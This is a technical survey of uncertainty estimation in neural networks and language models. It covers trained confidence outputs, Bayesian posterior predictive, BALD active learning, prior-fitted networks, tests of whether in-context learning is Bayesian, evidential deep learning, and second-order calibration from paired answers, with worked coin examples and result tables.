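Training everything at once made the model's first figure collapse to a handful of values. The success rate is the same for all attempts at a question, so the first Brier term varies little between them, and the other rewards outweighed it. Training this figure alone at first solved the problem. This stage took 400 of the 500 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 with the 30-billion one.

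On new mathematics problems, the smaller model's second figure had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that states only one figure and 0.092 for the version of RLCR. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about a point lower than with correctness-only training. With the larger model, *CALIBER*'s ECE was 0.022, almost the same as the runner-up's 0.023. But the runner-up's figures, though well calibrated on average, were useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.508 compared with 0.797 for *CALIBER*.

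The model revised its confidence only slightly after answering. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

To test whether matching the targets matters, the researchers swapped them, training the first figure on individual results and the second on the success rate. In theory, this should harm the second figure more. The first is based only on the question, so it cannot reflect whether a particular attempt will succeed, and training it on individual results still moves it toward the success rate, only with more noise. But training the second on the success rate gives a right and a wrong attempt at the same question the same target, so the training no longer rewards telling them apart.

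The results mostly agree. On three sets of unfamiliar questions, the swapped version had a higher ECE than *CALIBER* with both models. On TriviaQA, for example, its ECE was 0.128 against 0.082 with the smaller model and 0.256 against 0.111 with the larger one. But on familiar mathematics, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE with the smaller model, at 0.024 against 0.028. The comparison for the larger model may be uneven, because the only schedule given for the swapped version has 400 steps of initial training, four times as many as *CALIBER* used at that size.

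*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. A model could earn any of these rewards partly by judging how hard a question looks, a concern Kadavath and colleagues raised about P(IK).

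## How does self-reported confidence differ from Bayesian uncertainty?

Self-reported confidence and Bayesian uncertainty can both be expressed as a percentage attached to an answer. Self-reported confidence is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. If developers trained it on answers labeled right or wrong, it roughly matches how often similar answers were right. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty is about its weights, and it becomes a probability for the answer only when the network's predictions are averaged over the posterior distribution of those weights, which gives the posterior predictive.

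| | Introspective confidence | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Whether this answer is right | Which weight setting is right |
| What it averages over | Past cases that look alike to the estimator | Weight settings that fit the data |
| Main cost | Marked answers for training, then one extra output or a few tokens | Several weight samples or networks for every question |
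| What must hold | New cases resemble the training cases | The prior and model are sound, and the approximation is accurate |

Either condition for trust can fail without the other. Suppose each coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, and 80% of the unknown coins favor heads, but the designer's prior splits them 50–50. The Bayesian prediction for a first flip is 50% heads, while a confidence output trained on past flips learns the true rate of 74%. If 80% of the coins later favor tails, heads come up only 26% of the time. The trained output is still 74%, which is now further off than the Bayesian 50%.

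Verbal confidence from a prompt alone has neither safeguard, because nobody trained it against marked answers and nobody chose a prior for it.

### When the two agree

Suppose a model trained on data D gives the answer a to an input x. The answer is right exactly when the true outcome y equals a, so

P(a is right | x, D) = P(y = a | x, D) = ∫ p(a | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The integral is the posterior predictive probability of a, which equals the true probability of being right if some weight setting matches the process that produced the data, the prior gives the correct odds for each setting, and the network computes the posterior exactly. A proper score is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Under these conditions, the best-scoring confidence estimate based on all of x and D is therefore the posterior predictive probability, which combines aleatoric and epistemic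 uncertainty.

For example, suppose many coins with unknown biases are each flipped once, and a model predicts that each coin's second flip will match its first. Bayes' rule gives each prediction 82% confidence. A confidence output trained on the results would learn the same figure, because 82% of the predictions are correct. It would not need to represent any coin's bias.

A confidence estimate that uses less information than the posterior predictive can be calibrated and still differ from it. Suppose half of the coins are fair, half have an unknown bias, and the confidence output has no information about which kind each coin is. The best it can do is report 66% every time, which is calibrated because 66% of its predictions are right. The posterior predictive is 50% for the fair coins and 82% for the others.

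Even the best possible report does worse than a forecast from someone who knows the right weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* shows that the expected shortfall in logarithmic score equals the epistemic uncertainty. For the first flip of the unknown coin, the shortfall is the 0.531 bits from Section 2.

### What a single percentage leaves out

A report of 50% is correct for both a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, so a reader can't infer the kind of uncertainty from the report. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves a version of this for numerical predictions. Suppose a model predicts a measurement with a bell curve whose variance is 4. Uncertainty about the true value could contribute 1 and instrument noise 3, or the other way around, because any split that adds up to 4 gives the same bell curve.

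A more accurate prediction does not help, because it still lacks the information needed to identify the split. Further assumptions or extra training signals can make the split identifiable.

A Bayesian neural network separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but according to *JUCAL* (2026), the ratio between them depends heavily on the choice of prior.

### Deciding whether to answer

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −3, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

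p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 75%. More generally, if a right answer earns g points and a wrong one loses l, the threshold is l / (g + l).

For a single decision that someone has to make now, total confidence is enough, provided it is calibrated, and the kind of uncertainty doesn't matter. After one head, the unknown coin has an 82% chance of landing heads again, so predicting heads has an expected score of 0.28. A coin known to land heads 82% of the time gives the same expected score, although there is no epistemic uncertainty about its bias.

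A single confidence number is not enough when many decisions depend on the same unknown. Suppose a system has to predict 100 flips of one coin in advance, gains 1 point for each correct prediction, loses 3 for each wrong one, and always says "heads". If the coin is fair, the system gets about 50 right and scores about −100. If the coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time, the system gets about 90 or about 10 right and scores about +60 or −260. The average is −100 in both cases, but anyone who has to limit the worst outcome would want to know which kind of coin it is.

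The difference also matters if the system can gather evidence before it answers, like the gambler in Section 1. Under this scoring, seeing one flip of the unknown coin is worth up to 0.28 points, while seeing a flip of the fair coin is worth nothing.

### Deciding what data to collect

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. Labels are often expensive, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from each one. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the unknown parameters.

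Computing this directly is slow. For each candidate example, the algorithm has to imagine every possible label, update the posterior, and measure the remaining uncertainty about the weights. With 1,000 unlabeled images and ten classes, that means 10,000 updates. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged the same quantity so that it requires only the current posterior:

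score(x) = H[y | x, D] − average over θ of H[y | x, θ]

This is the mutual information from Section 2, which measures how much the predictions from different weight settings disagree. Houlsby and colleagues therefore called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

Total uncertainty is a poor guide to which of the two coins to flip next. After one flip of the unknown coin, its total uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.680 bits, while the fair coin's stays at 1 bit. An algorithm that always chooses the highest total would flip the fair coin from then on and learn nothing more. BALD scores the unknown coin 0.211 and the fair coin 0, so it keeps flipping the unknown one.

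Houlsby and colleagues found the same failure with Gaussian process classifiers. Choosing by total entropy performed poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. On data without noise, it is equivalent to BALD. It also did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Across all the classification datasets, every other method needed more labels on average than BALD to come close to the accuracy of training on every available example. The nearest competitor needed a median of only 1.4 more, but it used far more computation and had access to the test inputs.

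BALD treats all information about the weights as equally valuable, but *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that some of it may not improve the predictions that users need. For example, BALD could use up a medical classifier's labeling budget on a type of scan that the hospital never takes. Avoiding this requires specifying which inputs matter, which BALD provides no way to do.

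### Prior-fitted networks

If a network can learn the posterior predictive by counting, as in the coin example, then it could learn Bayesian prediction from simulated data. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, developed this idea into prior-fitted networks. They use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and train it as follows:

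1. Draw a random task from the prior, for example by giving a small neural network random weights.
2. Use the task to generate a dataset of inputs and outputs.
3. Show the transformer some of the input–output pairs, along with other inputs whose outputs are hidden.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to reduce −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability it gives to a hidden output y.
5. Repeat with a new task.

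Müller and colleagues prove that the average loss equals the cross-entropy between the posterior predictive and the transformer's output, so it is lowest when the two are the same. If the simulated tasks were coins of unknown bias, the transformer would learn to output an 82% probability of heads after seeing one head, because 82% of the hidden flips after one head would be heads.

After training, the transformer takes a real dataset as input and makes predictions in a single pass, without updating its weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation needed for learning from test time to a one-time training phase. For Bayesian neural networks with two small layers, the prior-fitted network matched the performance of variational inference about 1,000 times faster, and that of an advanced form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about 10,000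 times faster. These figures exclude the initial training time.

Müller and colleagues also tested the method on 20 real tabular datasets, with only 30 labeled examples each. Its expected calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.089 for a Bayesian neural network trained by variational inference and 0.066 for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. They had tuned the range of simulated tasks on six other datasets.

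A prior-fitted network is trained on simulated tasks, which also serve as its prior. The two conditions for trust in the table above therefore become one, and the predictions are trustworthy if real data resemble the simulations. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about TabPFN, a widely used prior-fitted network for tabular data, whose uncertainty depends on the prior its designers built.

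*JUCAL* notes that TabPFN outputs only its total uncertainty, without dividing it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Bergna and colleagues separated the two by training one output to predict the noise-free value and another to predict the noise level, since the simulator provides both for every example it generates. They then used the epistemic part to choose which settings to try next when tuning other machine-learning models. This usually worked better than using the total uncertainty from otherwise identical networks, though the gains were smaller on artificial optimization problems.

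Another method recovers the split from an existing network without retraining it. The network predicts the next outcome, draws one at random from that prediction, adds it to the data as if it were real, and repeats. The prediction stays at 50% for the fair coin, but for the unknown coin it moves to 82% or 18% after the first simulated flip and eventually settles near 90% or 10%. Over many runs, the final predictions form a distribution over the coin's bias, which statisticians call a martingale posterior. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, applied the procedure to TabPFN and found that the resulting ranges contained the true values about as often as they should.

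### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Several researchers have proposed that this is a form of Bayesian inference. If so, a language model would be a kind of prior-fitted network, trained on text instead of simulated tasks.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this using the martingale property, which the simulated flips above rely on. The property is that outcomes a model draws from its own predictions should not change those predictions on average, because they contain no new information. For the unknown coin, half of the simulated flips raise the prediction to 82% and half lower it to 18%, so the average is still 50%. A predictor that treats the order of the data as irrelevant, as a Bayesian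 would for flips of one coin, must have this property.

Researchers gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of outcomes and had each model continue the list many times. They then compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model.

- **Coin flips.** After 50 observed flips, most models passed on continuations of 25 flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Violations were more frequent with continuations of 100.
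- **Numbers from a bell curve.** In the main test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference model in other settings.
- **Patient records in words.** Each record gave the presence or absence of a symptom and a disease. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models shown for this test, deviated.

A further test measured whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as the prompt contains more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt contained few. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They concentrated on short continuations because small errors accumulate in long ones, where a 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps.

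Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favorable conclusion. All of their models favored heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. But when the prompt included more flips, the predictions moved toward the true rate. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors.

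Their own measurements suggest a second problem. They fitted a rule in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ. Standard Bayesian updating for a single coin has γ = 1, but the best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. This gives an effective memory, 1 / (1 − γ), of about eight flips for the first model and two for the second. With so short a memory, a model's estimate of a coin's bias stays uncertain however many flips it sees. However, the test sequences switched from 75% to 25% heads halfway through, so some forgetting was appropriate.

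Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, kept the bias constant. They showed seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 flips, one per message, and compared each prediction with the Bayesian value for a uniform prior:

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

For example, this gives 70% after six heads in eight flips. The predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the different biases more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far toward 0% or 100%.

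Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of the next flip also cannot show how much evidence a model has taken into account. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests this by adding 8, 16 or 32 new flips to an earlier record and measuring how far the prediction moves. With a uniform prior and no earlier flips, 12 heads in 16 new flips should raise the prediction from 50% to 72%. After an earlier record of 50 heads and 50 tails, the same new flips should raise it only to 53%.

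Other studies use evidence in words. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) had models complete sentences such as "My favourite author is", with and without a clue about the speaker's taste. They used each model's own probabilities to calculate how far the clue should shift the odds between two authors, then compared this with the actual shift. The correlation was positive in every model and rose with size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters. But every model shifted the odds too little. In the Qwen model, a clue that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 3.

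*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured the verbal confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions given with different kinds of supporting text.

| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Irrelevant evidence | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
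| Conflicting evidence | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Irrelevant text reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy by 14 percentage points and its confidence by almost the same amount. Kim, Kim and Thorne count the drop in confidence as a failure, because irrelevant text should not change a Bayesian's confidence. But the lower confidence was a better estimate of whether GPT-3.5 was right than unchanged confidence would have been. If a model does not process evidence as a Bayesian would, its confidence must reflect the errors it actually makes to be accurate. GPT-3.5's confidence did not always do so. On grade-school math problems, conflicting evidence raised its confidence from 74.0% to 93.1%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

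Together, the studies support the claim that language models usually shift their predictions in the direction the evidence points, but not that those predictions can be treated as an exact posterior predictive. All the models with reported results are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The coin-flip studies by Gupta and colleagues and by Samanta and colleagues also read probabilities directly from the model, so it could not work through Bayes' rule before answering.

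### Why agreement between samples is not a posterior

Output consistency and Bayesian uncertainty are easy to confuse because both involve disagreement. But when researchers ask a language model the same question ten times, all ten answers come from one weight setting and differ only because the software picks tokens at random. With a single setting, the mutual information between the prediction and the weights is zero, however much the answers vary.

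Suppose a network has seen too little data about the unknown coin, and training happened to end with weights that give heads a 90% probability. About nine out of ten samples will be heads, which looks like strong agreement. Another training run on the same data might have ended at 10%, but you couldn't learn this by drawing more samples from the first network.

Disagreement between samples can still come from ignorance. A language model whose training data rarely included the Swahili word "kichwa" may split its probability between "head" and "tail", so its samples will vary. But they would vary in the same way if it were predicting the flip of a fair coin. Measures of agreement between samples, including semantic entropy, therefore reflect the total uncertainty in one network's output. They can help find errors, but they don't separate ignorance from chance.

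Falck and colleagues point out that continued sequences can identify epistemic uncertainty, but separate one-step samples cannot. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has a fixed but unknown bias, equally likely to be 90% or 10% heads. Ten separate predictions of the next flip would average five heads for either coin. If an exact Bayesian predictor instead generated ten flips in a row, treating each as evidence for the next, it would usually produce about five heads for the fair coin, but about nine or about one for the unknown coin.

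In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer each multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text, so that each answer could influence the next. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Starting the text with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

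Even a sequence with the property gives a distribution over what the prompt doesn't specify, such as a coin's bias, not over the network's weights. Measuring uncertainty about the weights requires varying them, as ensembles and Bayesian adapters do.

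## Can a network learn to tell ignorance from chance?

Ensembles and Bayesian adapters separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by comparing several predictions for each question. A single network that could output its own epistemic uncertainty would need neither the extra computation nor a posterior. But ordinary labeled data don't contain the information needed to train such an output, so successful methods need another source for it.

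### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

An ordinary classifier gives both coins a 50% chance of heads. A second-order prediction is a probability distribution over what that chance might be. It should put all its weight on 50% for the fair coin, and split its weight equally between 90% and 10% for the unknown coin. The spread of the distribution represents the epistemic uncertainty.

The best-known method of this kind is evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018. The network outputs a number α for each class, equal to 1 plus the "evidence" for that class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from Section 3 to more than two classes. With two classes and no evidence, the prediction is Beta(1, 1), which is flat. With 49 units of evidence for each class, it is Beta(50, 50), which has the same average of 50% but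 a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points.

This format cannot represent the right belief about the unknown coin. A Beta distribution whose parameters are both at least 1 never has two separate peaks, and its variance is at most 0.083, while the unknown coin's bias has a variance of 0.4² = 0.16.

Training such a network requires a loss that compares a whole distribution Q with a single observed outcome. The usual form is

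average over Q of the ordinary loss + λ × KL(Q ‖ flat distribution)

The first term favors probabilities that fit the outcome. The second term penalizes departures from the flat distribution, and λ sets its strength. (Evidential deep learning uses a variant that penalizes only the evidence for wrong classes.)

### Why ordinary labels are not enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that losses of this form do not reward faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty. With the first term alone and squared error as the ordinary loss, the honest report about the unknown coin has an average loss of 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41 if the coin lands heads. A report that is certain of 50% has a loss of 0.5² = 0.25. The losses are the same for tails, so the falsely certain report always scores better by 0.16, which is exactly the variance that the honest report expressed. For any convex loss,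 including the Brier and logarithmic scores, a completely certain report minimizes this term, however little data there is.

The penalty term prevents this, but it also keeps the reported uncertainty from shrinking to zero, however much data the network sees. With the logarithmic loss and λ = 1, the best report for a fair coin after unlimited flips is Beta(1.5, 1.5), with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. At λ = 0.1 it is Beta(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 14 points. This happens because the penalty applies to every training example and so grows as fast as the evidence.

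Bengs and colleagues required reported uncertainty to fall as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit. They show that too small a λ violates the first requirement and too large a λ violates the second.

A designer could weaken the penalty as the dataset grows, but would then be setting the uncertainty by hand. The simulation by Bengs and colleagues illustrates this, since its figures are consistent with a penalty applied once for the whole dataset. The table gives the entropy of the best report after 100,000 flips, from 0 bits for complete certainty to about 10 for a flat distribution. The last row, added for comparison, gives the approximate entropy of the exact posterior from a flat prior.

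| λ | Fair coin | Coin with 5% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 4.85 |
| Exact Bayesian updating | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A λ of 0.5 happens to be right for the fair coin, and 0.1 is about right for the other one. Choosing the right λ would require knowing the coin's bias in advance.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any other loss could do better. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Bengs and colleagues looked for a loss that would make honest reporting optimal for second-order distributions too, and concluded that there seems to be none.

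Suppose each training example is one flip of a new coin. Fair coins land heads half the time, and so, on average, do coins of unknown bias whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for both kinds of coin, and any report that is best for one is also best for the other. A loss that depends on one outcome at a time cannot make "certainly 50%" the single best report for the fair coin and "90% or 10%" the single best report for the unknown one.

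For classification, the theorem by Bengs and colleagues covers two types of loss. The first type varies almost continuously and is lower exactly when the report's average probability for the observed outcome is higher. The second type is sometimes lower for a report with a lower average probability for that outcome, as can happen when the loss pulls reports toward the flat distribution. This type must also meet a condition on how it treats the remaining classes. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two types do not cover every loss.

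As worded, the theorem is also slightly too strong. With two classes, applying the Brier score to the report's average meets the conditions for the first type, and an honest report then always has the best possible expected score. But every other report with the same average has the same expected score, so there is no incentive to report the spread honestly. The coin argument doesn't depend on the theorem's conditions, and it rules out any loss under which an honest report scores better than every alternative.

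Evidential methods might still be useful in the many applications that only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. The theorems don't rule out that the reported spread is larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, even if its absolute size means little. They also leave open a usable range of λ between "too small" and "too large". Bengs and colleagues concede this gap in their 2022 paper, although they expect tighter bounds to narrow it. Neither possibility gives users a reason to take the reported amount of uncertainty at face value.

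### Subtracting the noise from the error

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, start from a different definition. (The title stands for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction".) They define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid:

epistemic uncertainty = expected error − noise

The noise is the aleatoric part. With squared error, the difference equals the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true probability.

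They estimate it by training an error predictor, like those in Section 3, on the model's errors on held-out examples, and then subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted error.

For the coins in Section 1, a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, so the error predictor learns 0.25 for both coins, and only subtracting the noise distinguishes them. The noise is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.09 for the unknown one, which leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 0 for the fair coin and 0.16 for the unknown one.

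Estimating the noise generally takes repeated outcomes for the same input. If someone flips the same coin twice and scores heads as 1 and tails as 0, half the squared difference between the two scores equals the noise on average. Two flips of a fair coin differ half the time, so the noise is 0.25. If a coin lands heads 90% or 10% of the time, two flips differ 18% of the time, so the noise is 0.09. Biologists estimate noise in a similar way by repeating an experiment under the same conditions.

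Repetition is unnecessary when the noise is known to be zero, as in a deterministic simulation. If the noise can't be estimated, Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting it to zero and treating the result as an upper limit on the network's ignorance. The method then no longer distinguishes ignorance from chance, but it can still rank inputs correctly if the noise is about the same for all inputs.

Measured error has an advantage over disagreement between weight settings because it includes mistakes caused by wrong assumptions. Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to points from both ends of a curve. In the gap between them, the true curve ran far outside the model's uncertainty band. Adding five more points reduced the model's uncertainty to almost zero everywhere, even though it had been badly wrong about the gap. An error predictor trained on the first model's actual mistakes gave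 a more reasonable estimate of uncertainty.

Lahlou and colleagues designed the method mainly for active learning, where labels are too scarce to set some aside. Researchers can instead test the current model on each new example before adding it to the training data. But training on an example usually lowers the model's error on it, so the recorded error soon becomes outdated. The method therefore gives the error predictor extra inputs, such as how dense the training data are near the example and how much an ensemble disagrees about it.

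They argue that this also addresses the concerns of Bengs and colleagues, because the estimate now depends on the dataset as well as the input. The estimate can therefore fall as the model learns, but a separate noise estimate is still needed.

### Two answers to the same question

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds the repeated outcomes into training. Each training example has an input and two independent answers to it, such as labels from two randomly chosen people. The model learns to predict the first answer from the input, and the second from the input and the first answer. The paper compares using the first answer to copying from a neighbor, which only helps a student who doesn't know the answer. How much the first answer changes the prediction of the second therefore measures the model's ignorance.

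Suppose the training data consist of many coins, each flipped twice. After a first flip of heads, the prediction for the second stays at 50% for the fair coin and rises to 82% for the unknown one, as before. The formula for the epistemic variance is

V = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

where p(y | x) is the probability of answer y, and p(y | y, x) is its probability as the second answer when the first was also y.

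| | First prediction | After one head | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Unknown coin | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 |

The 0.16 is the true variance of the unknown coin's bias. The chance of two heads is the average of the squared bias, or 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. Subtracting the square of the average bias, 0.25, leaves the variance. Pairs of flips therefore distinguish the two kinds of coin, which single flips cannot do.

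Johnson and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. They call a model second-order calibrated if, among inputs it does not distinguish, its prediction equals the average of the true probabilities and its reported variance equals their actual variance. For more than two classes, the definition also includes the covariances between them. They prove that a model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense is also second-order calibrated, and that every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs. Developers can therefore train on pairs with the standard logarithmic loss, which is proper, and don't need a proper second-order loss, which Bengs and colleagues found does not exist.

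Calibrated pairs also give a guarantee about individual predictions. If the variance is V, then for any β between 0 and 1, the true probability differs from the predicted one by √(V/β) or more in at most a share β of cases. For example, if a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for a group of coins, with a variance of 0.0005, then at least 95% of those coins have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%.

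Pairs recover only the distribution's average, variances and covariances. Suppose 36% of coins are fair, 32% always land heads and 32% always land tails. The average bias is again 50% and the variance is again 0.16, so a model of pairs would give the same figures as for the unknown coin. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that recovering more of the distribution would require more than two answers per input.

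### When ensembles and Gaussian processes are confident and wrong

The guarantee for pairs doesn't require a correct prior, which matters when every available weight setting is wrong in the same way. To test this, Johnson and colleagues created a problem with one numerical input x and a yes-or-no outcome, where the probability of "yes" oscillates rapidly near x = 0 and changes slowly elsewhere. They drew 25,000 inputs with two outcomes each and gave every method both outcomes.

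A Gaussian process and an ensemble of eight networks both failed to fit the rapid oscillations but gave low uncertainty estimates there. An ensemble measures only how much its members disagree, so a mistake they all share doesn't raise its uncertainty estimate. The Gaussian process assumed that the probability varied more smoothly than it did, and with so much data its posterior became narrow around the wrong curve. An evidential network fitted well around x = 2 but gave a high uncertainty estimate there. Johnson and colleagues varied λ and found no value that let the network identify the region it had failed to fit.

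The network trained on pairs did not fit the oscillations either, but its variance estimate matched its actual squared error. An ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the difference, because all four methods were close to calibrated by that measure.

The comparison makes the Gaussian process look somewhat worse than it should, because Johnson and colleagues chose a smoothness setting to illustrate the problem. Another setting scored higher on a standard model-selection test and fitted better, though still imperfectly. The researchers argue that such a mismatch would be harder to detect in real data.

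With training on pairs, the network's uncertainty estimates were too low for inputs outside the training range. The theorem applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, so the method detects poor fit but not unfamiliar inputs. Johnson and colleagues suggest combining it with another method that detects unfamiliar inputs.

### Tests on images and language

A real-world test requires knowing the true probabilities. The CIFAR-10H dataset approximates them, because more than 50 people labeled each of its 10,000 photographs. If 30% of them call a blurry image a cat and 70% call it a dog, those shares serve as the true probabilities. A model that predicts this split correctly should report low epistemic uncertainty, even though the image is ambiguous.

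Johnson and colleagues pretrained networks on 50,000 images outside CIFAR-10H, fine-tuned them on half of CIFAR-10H and tested them on the other half. They also created a harder version by scrambling the central pixels, which adds ignorance, and dividing each class into three subclasses with randomly assigned labels, which adds chance.

In the table, "reported" is the average epistemic variance a method reported, and "actual" is the average squared distance between its predictions and the annotators' shares. "Error" is the second-order calibration error, which compares the two within groups of similar reported variance. All figures are sums over the classes. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process.

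| Method | Reported | Actual | Error | Reported, harder | Actual, harder | Error, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary network, pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
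| SNGP, pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its reported variance did not change. Both networks trained on pairs reported much higher variance, in line with their errors. Training on pairs did not change SNGP's accuracy on the original images, which was 94.9%, the same as the ensemble's.

Evidential deep learning did worst, with 88.5% accuracy. Its penalty term made it give substantial probability to classes that no annotator had chosen. With ten classes, its output format also limits the reported variance to about 0.02 per class, which is too low to reflect the size of its actual errors.

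The advantage of pairs was less consistent when Johnson and colleagues only scrambled the pixels. A standard network that treated all its uncertainty as epistemic had an error of 0.051, slightly lower than the 0.056 of the ordinary network trained on pairs. SNGP with pairs reached 0.029. These figures come from a single training run, while those in the table are averages over eight. The results suggest that pairs help most when both kinds of uncertainty are substantial.

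To test the method on text, Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter language model from scratch to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training answer was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, such as its value, whether it is even or how its name is spelled. Early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the model learned only some of the digits.

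To correct for the number of possible true answers, the confidence measure divides the probability of an answer by its probability after the model has already seen that same answer:

C = p(y | x) / p(y | y, x)

For the 236th digit, which the model had learned, the answer "That's eight" had a probability of 5.7% at first and 5.5% after the model had seen that answer, so C was about 1. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the probability of "Sure, that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, so C was 0.25.

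If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the share of false answers is at most 1 minus the average C. In a test with 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share was usually slightly below this limit. Filtering by C left about as many false answers as the other methods, or fewer. Those methods included filtering by log-probability and grouping repeated samples by meaning.

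However, C sometimes exceeded 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model. In rare cases it was above 10,000, and most of those answers were wrong. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend discarding answers whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

In this guarantee, a "false" answer is only one that the source of the training data would never give. If the people who write the answers share a misconception, a model can repeat it with a C of 1.

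### What pairs cost

Every training example needs two independent answers to the same input, so a fixed labeling budget covers half as many different inputs. In use, the model only has to score its own answer twice, and no person has to provide a second answer.

It is easy to get two independent answers to the same prompt by asking two random annotators, but text from the web rarely contains such pairs. If two websites copied an answer from the same source, their shared wording would look like something the model should know. For questions with only one possible answer and one way to word it, a second answer would add no information, because the model's ordinary probability already measures its ignorance.

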